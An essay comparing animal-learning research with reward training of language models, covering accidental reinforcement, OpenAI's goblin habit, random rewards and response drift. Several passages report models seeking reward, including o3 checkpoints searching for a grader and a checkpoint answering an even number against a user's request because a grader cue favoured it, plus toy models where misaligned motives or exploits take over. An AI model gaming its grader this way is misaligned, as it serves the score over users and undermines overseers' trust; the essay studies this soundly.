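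Turner also predicted that trained agents would mostly not come to value reward itself. The o3 results make this prediction less reassuring to developers, but they don't contradict the account of the update rule. If thinking about the grader leads to higher-scoring answers, reward strengthens that thinking just as it strengthens careful arithmetic. In that case, training can select reward-seeking as a habit, and this habit was apparently becoming more common in o3.

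Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward. Their measure is meant to identify models that do represent it, but it does not show why a model follows the grader. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect another goal, such as avoiding changes to its weights. The researchers deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

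A behavior analyst could describe the late checkpoint more modestly and say that the grader's preference has become a cue. In training, responses that matched what the grader checked earned reward, so the model learned to look for signs of what the grader checks and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, gives an example that fits this description well. When a user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

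The difference between a cue and a goal matters for predicting behavior in new situations. A habit of following signs of a grader should have little effect when those signs are absent. A model with reward as its goal might search for a grader that nobody had mentioned, or find new ways to influence the score. Some o3 checkpoints did search their surroundings for a grader, which looks more like pursuing a goal, but searching could also be a habit that training had rewarded. To distinguish the two, researchers would need situations where familiar signs of grading suggest one action, but only a different action that was never trained earns reward.

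### What carries over to a deployed model

Indiscriminable contingencies in their usual form cannot sustain a model's behavior in deployment, because a deployed model usually earns no rewards and its weights stay fixed. The student in Schwarz and Hawkins's study, by contrast, kept earning rewards and learning from them, so uncertainty about which lesson counted could support good behavior in both lessons. Adding ungraded conversations to a model's training would not help either, because the algorithm does not update the weights on a conversation without a score.

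A developer could still use the idea within training. Suppose a model carries out a long task in two parts, and the grader randomly picks one to score after the model has finished. The expected score is the average of the scores the two parts would get, so careful work on either part raises it. This halves the amount of grading but makes the scores noisier. It could keep a model from working carefully only on the part it expects the grader to check. Nobody appears to have tested it for this purpose, and it would not address the difference between training and deployment.

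Making training resemble deployment is more promising because it changes which cues accompany reward and does not require the model to keep learning afterward. A language model's situation is also mostly text, which a developer can copy much more faithfully than a therapist can copy a child's home. Training prompts can include real requests with their typing errors, irrelevant details and half-finished files. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained OpenAI models on beneficial traits, the gains were smaller on evaluations that drew on real users' data, which is a reason to try this approach.

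Graded and ungraded conversations have to resemble each other closely. For example, a model might be able to detect five independent features, each twice as common in graded conversations as in ungraded ones. If the two kinds of conversation are equally common, the odds that a conversation with all five features is graded are $2^5$ to 1, or 32 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. If the developer removes one of the features, the probability is still 94%. Some differences may be impossible to remove, because a training exercise cannot have all the consequences of a real decision.

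Common stimuli should be considered untested in language models. The ICML study and OpenAI's report show that models can use signs that they are being tested, but neither compares a model trained on realistic prompts with one trained on obvious exercises. For a fair comparison, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on each kind of prompt, with the same tasks, grader and amount of training, and then measure the behavior in ordinary use.

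Carrying a training cue into deployment is easier. If a model learned a behavior under certain opening instructions, the developer can open every deployed conversation with the same instructions. The developer could also truthfully tell the model that people review some conversations. These measures might help, but the behavior would still depend on the cue. A reminder about reviewers could also lead a reward-seeking model to produce whatever it predicts reviewers will like, including answers that only look good.

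Even realistic training could leave a model reward-seeking. If the model could not tell which conversations were graded, it might behave well in all of them because any of them could be, and to the developer it would look the same as a model that cared about its users. To check, the developer could apply the contrastive method to copies saved before and after the realistic training and see whether the gap in the grader's favor had narrowed.

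## Accidental reinforcement

A reward can strengthen behavior that did not cause the reward. Behavior analysts call this accidental, or adventitious, reinforcement. Skinner thought he could produce it just by feeding pigeons on a timer.

### Food on a timer

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) put hungry pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day and gave them five seconds of access to grain at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers counting them agreed perfectly. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements toward the floor.

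Skinner proposed that a bird does more of whatever it happens to be doing when food arrives. The next delivery is then more likely to come during the same behavior, which strengthens it again. Food every 15 seconds produced these habits much more effectively than food every minute, since a longer wait leaves time for many unrewarded repetitions. One bird that hopped from side to side stopped when the food stopped and resumed when the food returned. After a second such break, it began walking around the cage instead, as one might expect if the habit depends on chance.

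In a simple model, a bird has probability $p$ of making a particular response when food arrives. If it makes that response, $p$ moves a tenth of the way toward 1, and otherwise a tenth of the way toward 0. Starting from 0.2, $p$ rises to 0.28 one time in five and falls to 0.18 four times in five, so the food doesn't change $p$ on average. But in each bird one response eventually replaces the others, and a response that starts at 20% does so in about one bird in five. If Skinner was right, different birds should end up with different habits.

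### The habits pigeons already have

Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the procedure in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971) but recorded behavior in much more detail. Four pigeons got food on a timer, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged about 8 seconds. An observer logged 16 kinds of behavior second by second, over dozens of sessions. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning in quarter circles or flapping their wings. In the last seconds before food, all four came to peck at the wall around the food opening.

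The way pecking arose is an even bigger problem for Skinner's account than the fact that the birds behaved alike. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly held their heads in the food opening, and they were most often doing this when food came. By Skinner's reasoning, the food should have strengthened this behavior, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird did not peck at all in its first seven sessions, then pecked at nearly full strength from the eighth. No bird gave up pecking once it had started.

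Staddon and Simmelhag argued that learning, like evolution, needs one process to produce variation and another to select from it. Food delivered on a timer doesn't select any behavior, so the result must come from whatever produces the behavior, including past experience and inborn ways of dealing with food. They compared Skinner's explanation to breeding white mice for 20 generations without selecting for color and then crediting "accidental selection" for the white offspring. Luck alone can make a mixed population uniform, so the comparison slightly overstates the case. But luck would turn some populations white and others brown, whereas these pigeons all ended up behaving alike.

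Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, also found that their pigeons behaved like one another, though the birds rarely pecked. When fed every 15 seconds, they stepped back and forth along the wall with the food hopper, bobbing their heads, swinging their necks and bumping the wall with their breasts. Several of the rituals Skinner described look like parts of this routine. In four experiments, Timberlake and Lucas tested whether chance pairings with food could explain the routine.

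| What the experimenters did | Expected if chance pairings decide | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained two birds to peck and two to turn, then fed them on a timer | The trained response continues | It faded, and the wall routine replaced it |
| Stopped the food for 12 sessions, then resumed it | A new habit may form | The same routine returned |
| Gave food sooner when the bird stayed near the wall | The routine increases clearly | No consistent increase |
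| Withheld food when the bird was near the wall | The routine does not develop | All four birds developed it, and three later did it less |

When Timberlake and Lucas moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of four birds mostly circled with their heads down, as pigeons do when searching the ground for food. The researchers concluded that regular feeding brings out parts of the species' normal food-seeking behavior, and that the surroundings determine which parts. Consequences still had some effect, since withholding food weakened the routine in most of the birds.

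Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, doubts that the later experiments really replicate Skinner's, because Skinner watched habits form while later researchers mostly studied behavior that had already settled. This objection is reasonable for Staddon and Simmelhag's main results, but Timberlake and Lucas saw the wall routine within the first two sessions. Skinner stood by his observation in chapter 11 of *Upon Further Reflection*, saying that he had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration and that the form of the ritual was "unpredictable". A demonstration without systematic records is weak evidence of unpredictability, because an audience notices differences between the birds more easily than similarities.

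### Superstition in people

Chance pairings seem to have more influence on people. In an experiment Ono published in 1987, 20 students sat in a booth with three levers and tried to earn points, which came on a timer regardless of what they did. Most fell into a pattern of lever pulling for a while, but only a few kept it up. One student began touching objects in the booth after a point happened to follow a touch, then switched to jumping after a point followed a jump. The student ended up repeatedly jumping to touch the ceiling with a slipper. An inborn feeding routine doesn't explain the jumping, although people may also form theories about what earns points and act on them.

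Accidental reinforcement can also occur alongside a real contingency. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, rewarded presses on one button every 30 seconds on average and never rewarded presses on a second. People often pressed the second button anyway, because a rewarded press on the first tended to follow soon after. Catania and Cutts then required a short delay between a press on the second button and any reward for the first. This weakened or ended the useless pressing in some people and kept others from starting it.

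Skinner's observation has therefore held up better than his explanation. Food on a timer does produce regular, useless behavior in pigeons, but mostly because it brings out a feeding routine they already have. Chance pairings with reward can strengthen behavior, at least in people and for a time. They are a particular concern when something else the learner does earns the reward, as is usually the case in fine-tuning. Part of a response earns the score, and the rest, like the second button, can be strengthened without having contributed to it.

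### Traits that come along with good answers

The covariance equation that Soubki and colleagues applied to fine-tuning describes this situation. Suppose half of a model's responses contain a compliment to the user, and an update multiplies the probability of those responses by a factor of 1.1 and of the rest by a factor of 0.9. The share with a compliment rises from 50% to 55%. The equation gives the same result if each response is scored 1 when it has a compliment and 0 when it doesn't. The average of factor times score is 0.5 × 1.1, or 0.55, and the average factor times the average score is 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. The covariance is the difference, 0.05, which equals the rise of five percentage points.

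For any trait that a response either has or lacks, the equation becomes

$$\Delta T = p\,(1-p)\,(\omega_1 - \omega_0),$$

where $p$ is the share of responses with the trait, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_0$ are the average factors for responses with and without it. A trait that no response has cannot spread, and a rare one spreads slowly at first. The table shows what happens if every update favors the trait by the same ratio of 1.1 to 0.9.

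| Updates | Trait starts at 50% | Trait starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 81% |

A developer who checked the rare trait after the first few updates would see almost nothing.

A single coincidence between a trait and reward does little harm in this kind of training. A trait unrelated to the score will be more common among the better answers to some prompts and among the worse answers to others, so the effects roughly cancel. A trait has to occur with reward repeatedly to spread reliably. Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiker" for a trait that spreads this way even though the reward does not target it.

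Researchers produced accidental reinforcement in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, while training it on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, which was an answer that another person had suggested. Only correct answers earned reward, whether or not they matched the hint. The researchers varied how often the hints were right and trained three copies of the model at each level, for 100 updates. To measure how far a copy followed hints, they asked it 512 questions, once with each of two different wrong hints, and checked whether its answer changed with the hint.

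| How often training hints were right | Copies that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints given | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. A hint is useful only if it is right more often than that, so one that is right half the time helps a model that can't yet do the arithmetic. The copies trained without hints eventually got 99% of the questions right when no hint was present, so following hints was never necessary.

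GRPO probably explains why some copies got stuck. A model that always follows the hint gives the same answer to each question eight times, so all eight get the same score and the weights don't change, even if the hint is wrong half the time. Copies with equally accurate hints ended up at opposite extremes, much as Reynolds's two pigeons came to respond to different cues.

Averaged over the three copies, the equation's estimate of the change in hint-following was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition. Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 features inside a larger model that was learning to solve word problems. The features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, although the reward depended only on the answers. The equation explains changes between two saved copies of a model but can't predict the rest of a training run, so a developer would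 have to keep measuring.

### OpenAI's goblins

In 2025 and 2026, several generations of OpenAI's widely used GPT models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors, though nobody had asked for this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the habit developed. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked that the check include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

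The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions of creatures were concentrated in responses from the "Nerdy" personality, an option that instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

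OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. As a made-up example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1 in 100 responses to 5 in 100, the rate without it might rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000. This pattern is consistent with training multiplying the probability of creature words by a similar factor everywhere. Keeping the habit to one setting would have required discrimination training, which here means rewarding the same words less when the prompt was absent.

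Reusing model outputs as training data probably made the overuse of these words worse. Developers often train later models on responses from earlier ones, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples that GPT-5.5 learned to imitate. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Imitating such examples makes a model use the words more often, which gives any reward that favors them more occurrences to reinforce.

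OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored mentioning the creatures, and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to reduce these mentions.

The report is good evidence that the Nerdy reward contributed, but it does not show how much came from reward and how much from imitation. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to train comparable models without one or the other. The comparison of outputs also leaves open whether the grader favored the words themselves or the playful passages they appeared in. A simple test is to replace "goblin" with a plainer word in the same outputs and score them again. If the scores fell, the word itself was earning reward and the grader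 needs correcting. If they stayed the same, the word just happened to appear in passages that were rewarded for other reasons.

### Rewards assigned by coin toss

In fine-tuning, the closest equivalent to food on a timer is a reward that does not depend on the response. Such a reward can still improve a model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes the best-known case, in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

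Rewards assigned by coin toss give every response an average advantage of zero, so they should not favor right answers. Shao and colleagues, who reported the Qwen result, suspected clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so with a 20% limit, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This could amplify the model's existing habits, and Qwen had a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

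*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the cap. Qwen often improved without the cap and sometimes got worse with it. The cap also affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. Clipping therefore probably doesn't explain the gains, although it did make the model's answers less varied.

Another possibility is contamination, meaning the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Random rewards might then just bring out memorized solutions, which would fit the poor results on AIME 2025. But contamination alone does not seem to be enough to produce the gains, because Chen and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also have seen the problems, did not improve similarly.

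They favor model strength as the explanation. If $n$ of a model's $G$ answers are right, they calculate that random rewards cost the right answers an average of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

in total advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, compared with correct grading. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. A strong model therefore loses less than a middling one, and its training should be steadier. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 answers are right, and in each case it equals the whole advantage that correct grading would have given. The formula helps explain why random rewards do a strong model little harm. It does not explain why they would make it better.

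Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model could not have memorized. They also tested whether the gains depend only on which responses happen to get rewarded. They took two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after further training on selected high-quality data. They had each checkpoint generate a set of responses and assigned random rewards to both sets. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

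| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so the difference must come from the learner. Luck also mattered a great deal. In the second row, the run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the average gain, while the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points each.

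Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompts still contained an instruction to solve a math problem, one checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, its accuracy never rose above 23%. They conclude that random rewards can make a skill more usable if the model already has it in some form and the prompt elicits it.

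This is close to Staddon and Simmelhag's point about pigeons. A reward given regardless of behavior can only bring out what the learner already does. Food on a timer brought out pecking because pigeons have a feeding routine, and rewards decided by coin toss sometimes brought out arithmetic because pretraining had already taught the model something about it. The instruction to solve a math problem influenced the models much as the position of the food hopper influenced the birds. The main difference is that the birds converged on much the same behavior, while the models' final accuracy varied enormously between runs, so chance affected the models' results more than the pigeons'.

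Improvement after reward training therefore does not show that the reward taught the behavior. Gupta and Joshi recommend including a run with random rewards for comparison. A developer who rewards honesty could do the same by shuffling the scores among the responses to each prompt. If the model trained on shuffled scores became just as honest, the improvement did not come from rewarding honest responses in particular. Because results vary so much between runs, one shuffled run would not be enough.

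### Rewarding the right part of the behavior

Animal trainers limit accidental reinforcement partly by rewarding promptly. The longer the gap between a behavior and its reward, the more other behavior can occur in between and gain strength instead. Delayed grading does not cause this problem in language model training, because the algorithm keeps the response and applies the score to exactly those tokens.

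Long responses create a similar problem, though, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Given enough samples, the updates to irrelevant text tend to cancel out, but not if that text usually accompanies a good answer. The advice to reward behavior promptly therefore carries over in altered form, as advice to score shorter stretches of text.

When a trainer can't avoid delaying a reward, a marker right after the response can help. Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas (1979) had rats choose between two arms of a maze and gave them food for the right choice only after a delay. The rats learned the task if the experimenters picked them up immediately after the choice, but not if the experimenters left them alone. A burst of light or noise also worked. The marker followed wrong choices as well as right ones, so the rats could not have used it to tell which was correct. The researchers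 concluded that it made the choice easier to remember when the food came.

A dog trainer's clicker is different because it follows only correct behavior and also signals that food is coming. The evidence that it helps is mixed. Smith and Davis (2008) taught dogs to touch a cone and found that a clicker did not speed up learning, although the dogs that had heard it kept responding longer once the food stopped. Chiandetti and colleagues (2016) compared a clicker, a spoken word and food alone in 51 dogs and found no reliable difference. When food comes quickly anyway, there is little delay for a click or word to fill.

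*Alignment Fine-Tuning* advises marking where a model's response goes right or wrong, based on its author's practice of training rats with beeps. It reports that the food can become intermittent as long as the beeps stay reliable. A marker that aids memory, like the one in the maze experiment, would probably do nothing for a model, because the algorithm already has the whole response on record. A marker that identifies the good step would be useful, but that amounts to giving the step its own score.

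The second try that the post recommends after an error could start just before the model went wrong. Trainers give animals a second try so that they can compare a wrong and a right action in the same situation and learn what made the difference. GRPO already does something similar when it samples several answers to one prompt. Starting the samples partway through a response would limit the comparison to what the model did after that point.

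Suppose a model has written half a solution, and the trainer samples four ways of finishing it, two right and two wrong. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update pushes tokens in the shared first half up twice and down twice, which cancels out, so it strengthens or weakens only what came after. A related method, VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024), estimates the value of each step by finishing the solution several times from that point. It reached higher accuracy on mathematics problems than the standard algorithm, with fewer updates. Redoing a failed step thus carries over to model training, but as parallel attempts instead of a correction after each mistake. These attempts require a lot of extra sampling.

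### Scoring steps and criteria

It takes less work to have another model score each step directly. This makes credit more precise if the scores are accurate, but they often aren't. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which 43% of a model's gain in reward vanished when researchers rephrased its responses, so much of the gain had come from style. In another case, researchers used a step-scoring model to grade whole answers, and accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%. Each additional score is another chance to reward something irrelevant. Marking the right moment therefore carries over as step-level credit if the step scores are reliable.

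Graders can also use a rubric, a list of separate criteria such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous side effect. This ties the reward to stated reasons, which should make accidental reinforcement of things like goblins less likely. But the scores are usually added into a single reward for the whole response, so a rubric makes it clearer why a response earns reward but not which part of it does.

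A better grader can reduce errors in applying a rubric, but it does not help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak grader increasingly gave credit for medical criteria that the answers did not meet, and the share of wrong decisions among newly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong grader showed no such trend. But when other models judged the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the strong grader on 78.4% of prompts.

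If the developer already knows which trait is spreading, the reward can include a penalty for it. Soubki and colleagues propose

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda s,$$

where $s$ measures the unwanted trait and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They have not tested it. The penalty resembles the delay that Catania and Cutts added, since both keep the useless behavior from being followed by full reward.

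With GRPO, even a small penalty can have a large effect. Suppose all four answers to a problem are right, but two contain an unnecessary compliment and lose 0.2 points, so the scores are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as for two right and two wrong answers. A penalty of 0.01 would give the same result. The developer should therefore make sure the measure of the trait doesn't count legitimate uses, such as when a question is actually about frogs.

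Finding the trait is harder. Users and employees had already noticed the goblins when OpenAI found them by comparing outputs for the same task with and without the words. A developer could run similar comparisons throughout training, looking for words or habits that are more common in high-scoring than in low-scoring responses to the same prompt. This would take fairly little extra compute, because the training run has already produced and scored the responses.

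## Drift in rewarded behavior

A behavior can change while still earning reward, as happened when OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins in their answers. Behavior analysts know of several causes of such response drift, each requiring a different remedy. The contingency may leave some feature of the response unspecified, older habits may return, or the trainer may gradually start to apply a different standard.

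### What the contingency leaves open

*Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1951 experiment in which Antonitis let hungry rats poke their noses anywhere along a slot 50 cm wide. A rat left the feeding compartment, poked the slot at least once and went back for food. A poke anywhere along the slot earned the same food, but the pokes became more concentrated in one area as training went on. They spread out when the food stopped and became concentrated again when it returned.

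Reward can make a behavior more uniform even in features that don't affect whether it is rewarded, without determining which form becomes most common. Benavides and colleagues gave six rats five levers, any of which could produce condensed milk. One rat came to press mostly the first lever, another mostly the fifth, and two others each divided most of their presses between two levers. These patterns were stable from session to session.

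The researchers measured variety in bits, from 0 when a rat pressed only one lever to 2.3 when it pressed all five equally. Five of the six rats stayed around 1.5. In a separate experiment, where only the middle lever produced milk, the rats ranged from 0.1 to 1.3. The rats thus varied more when the reward did not depend on which lever they pressed, though they still had favorites.

Variety rose in both experiments once the milk stopped. But the researchers had also moved the rats to a box with different lights, sounds and smells, which may explain some of the increase. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) raise a similar objection to the many studies that found more variation during extinction in pigeons, rats and people. Stopping the reward also changes what the animal expects and how often it responds, and either could affect the variation.

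### Why the more common wording takes over

Suppose a model has two equally good ways of wording a right answer. If all the sampled answers are right, GRPO changes nothing, but if some are wrong, the more common wording tends to take over. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, demonstrated this in 2026 with a toy model that chooses among three responses, two of which earn the same high reward. Both good responses have the same advantage, but the model produces one of them more often, so more updates strengthen it. On average, the ratio of their probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ changes at the rate

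$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = A\,(p_1 - p_2),$$

where $A$ is the advantage they share. The ratio keeps growing as long as some wrong answers remain. The table applies this rule to a model that starts with 40% of its answers in one wording, 10% in the other, and 50% wrong.

| Wrong answers | Common wording | Rare wording | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 8.4% | 10 to 1 |
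| 1% | 96% | 3.2% | 30 to 1 |

The rare wording becomes less likely even though it earns full reward every time. Chance also matters when each update uses only a few samples. Geodesic ran many simulations in which the two good responses started out equally likely, and different runs came to favor different responses, especially with small samples and large steps. Benavides and colleagues saw a similar divergence among their rats.

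The same reasoning applies to a model's motives. In another of Geodesic's toy models, an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking produce the same behavior in training, so they earn the same rewards. Whichever is more common at the start takes over, and the developer sees no difference until the model meets situations outside its training. This would be a good reason to establish the intended motive before reward training begins. Geodesic cautions that toy models don't prove that large language models behave this way. It cites one experiment in which language models showed similar dynamics (Barzdukas et al., 2026), but the researchers had deliberately built those models as mixtures of characters.

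### Longer answers and mixed languages

When a grader checks only the final answer, the contingency doesn't specify the length or language of the reasoning. Both changed when the Chinese company DeepSeek used reward on checkable tasks to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it described in 2025. The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

Some of that growth was probably useful, because longer reasoning helps with hard problems. But the original form of GRPO also encourages length by accident. It divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in it, so an advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 per token in one of 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Liu and colleagues (2025) removed this division in their variant, Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers did not keep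 getting longer. An animal trainer would call the division an error in delivering the reward, since the grader had scored both answers the same.

Changes of language are harder to interpret. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, and that other advanced models sometimes write passages that look like nonsense to people. When Jose (2025) removed such passages, the models did considerably worse, so the passages evidently helped, unlike a rat's preference for one end of a slot. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* concludes that such drift probably arises when models train with reward on reasoning tasks that are new to them.

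Whether a drifting feature is useful matters to a developer because penalizing a useful feature may reduce accuracy, while penalizing an idle habit should not. When DeepSeek trained the successor model, R1, it added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language and reported a slight loss of performance.

### Old habits that return

Keller and Marian Breland studied with Skinner and then trained animals for shows, advertising and television. They had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species when they described a series of failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961). A raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin, but it was reluctant to drop the coin into a metal box and rubbed it against the inside first. When it had to deposit two coins to get food, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse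 over time, although it earned no food.

Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and at first did so quickly. After weeks or months they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air, and making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day.

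Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands concluded that learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior, even when the animal loses food as a result, and called this instinctive drift. Many behavior analysts thought the couple had abandoned the field. In an interview in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland Bailey recalls that Skinner thought so too at first.

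Staddon and Simmelhag later suggested that instinctive drift resembles Pavlovian conditioning. In their account, when a coin regularly comes before food, the animal starts to treat the coin the way it treats food. This explanation fits the effect of hunger, which should strengthen food-related behavior whether or not that behavior earns a reward.

One of the Brelands' examples needs no such explanation. A chicken only had to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds, but more than half of the chickens started to scratch the floor vigorously while they waited. The Brelands turned this into a "dancing chicken" exhibit. Scratching is also instinctive, but the chickens lost no food by it because the contingency left them free to do other things while they waited.

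In language models, habits from pretraining might act like instincts. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) could study this closely in *Echo Chamber* because they pretrained their own small models and knew exactly what was in the data. The data included solutions to math problems in three recognizable formats, two in computer code and one in ordinary language. The researchers then rewarded the models for right answers to grade-school math problems, whatever the format.

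Almost every model soon settled on one format, not always the one it had used most at first, and largely dropped the others. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, called TinyGSM, but switched to TinyGSM within a single pass through the training problems. Models of this size usually settled on TinyGSM because it gave them the most right answers. Larger models, with about a billion weights, tended to settle on ordinary language, even when it was neither the most common nor the most accurate format at the start.

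Zhao and colleagues also saw models converge on details that could hardly affect accuracy. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first mixed two kinds of quotation marks in its code, then settled on one.

The closest thing to the Brelands' pigs was a model whose pretraining data included twice as many solutions in the rival code format. It started with a similar mixture of formats but converged on the rival one, even though its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate. It ended up less accurate than the model that converged on TinyGSM, and it got worse near the end of training. Unlike the pigs, though, it never mastered a well-rewarded behavior and then abandoned it.

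There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that models drift as the pigs did. The update rule strengthens responses that score above average, and it has no separate process by which a prompt that predicts reward would bring out unrewarded behavior. In another toy model, Geodesic compared honest attempts at a task, which succeed 80% of the time, with an exploit that always works. If the exploit was rare at first, the model learned to make honest attempts, and this early habit delayed the switch to the exploit but did not prevent it given enough further training. So pretraining strongly influences which rewarded behavior takes over, but "instinctive drift" is a misleading name for this.

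### When the trainer's standard moves

Sometimes the learner changes because the trainer has changed. Behavior analysts worry about such changes mostly in people who record behavior, and they call the problem observer drift. Observers who learn the same definitions can gradually start to apply them differently. Colleagues who work together may drift in the same way, and then checking whether they agree won't reveal the problem.

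Observers score differently when they know they are being checked. In 1970 Reid found that observers' records were much less reliable when the observers thought nobody was checking. Romanczyk and colleagues (1973) used two assessors with different standards, and observers shifted their scoring toward whichever assessor they knew would check them. To get an accurate estimate of reliability, a researcher has to check without warning.

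Trainers can also apply the right definition but deliver the wrong consequence. St. Peter Pipkin, Vollmer and Sloman (2010) deliberately introduced mistakes into a treatment that rewards a good alternative to a problem behavior. Rewarding the problem behavior did more damage than failing to reward the alternative.

A grading program's standards don't drift through fatigue or gradual changes in how a term is defined. Freezing a grader model gives it much of the same stability. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) used a frozen model with a written rubric to train systems that generate and edit images, and rewards fluctuated less during training than with conventional reward models. The paper partly attributes this to the frozen grader, but the rubric also replaced graded scores with yes-or-no judgments, which may have helped as much.

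A frozen grader can still become less accurate because the responses it judges change. The weak grader in the medical study described earlier increasingly gave undeserved credit as training went on. Someone looking only at the scores would find this hard to distinguish from a grader whose standard had become more lenient. Evaluators can tell the two apart by rescoring an old set of responses and having careful reviewers check the scores for new ones. If the old responses get different scores than before, the grader has changed. If their scores are the same but the reviewers disagree with the new scores, the model has started producing responses that the grader misjudges.

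A model can improve even if its grader makes mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training with a grader that makes random errors. The outcome depends on the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.6, and the model still improves, but more slowly. If it accepts 60% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, the difference is negative, and the model learns to give wrong answers. In this analysis, missed rewards and mistaken rewards do equal harm, which was not the case in St. Peter Pipkin and colleagues' experiments.

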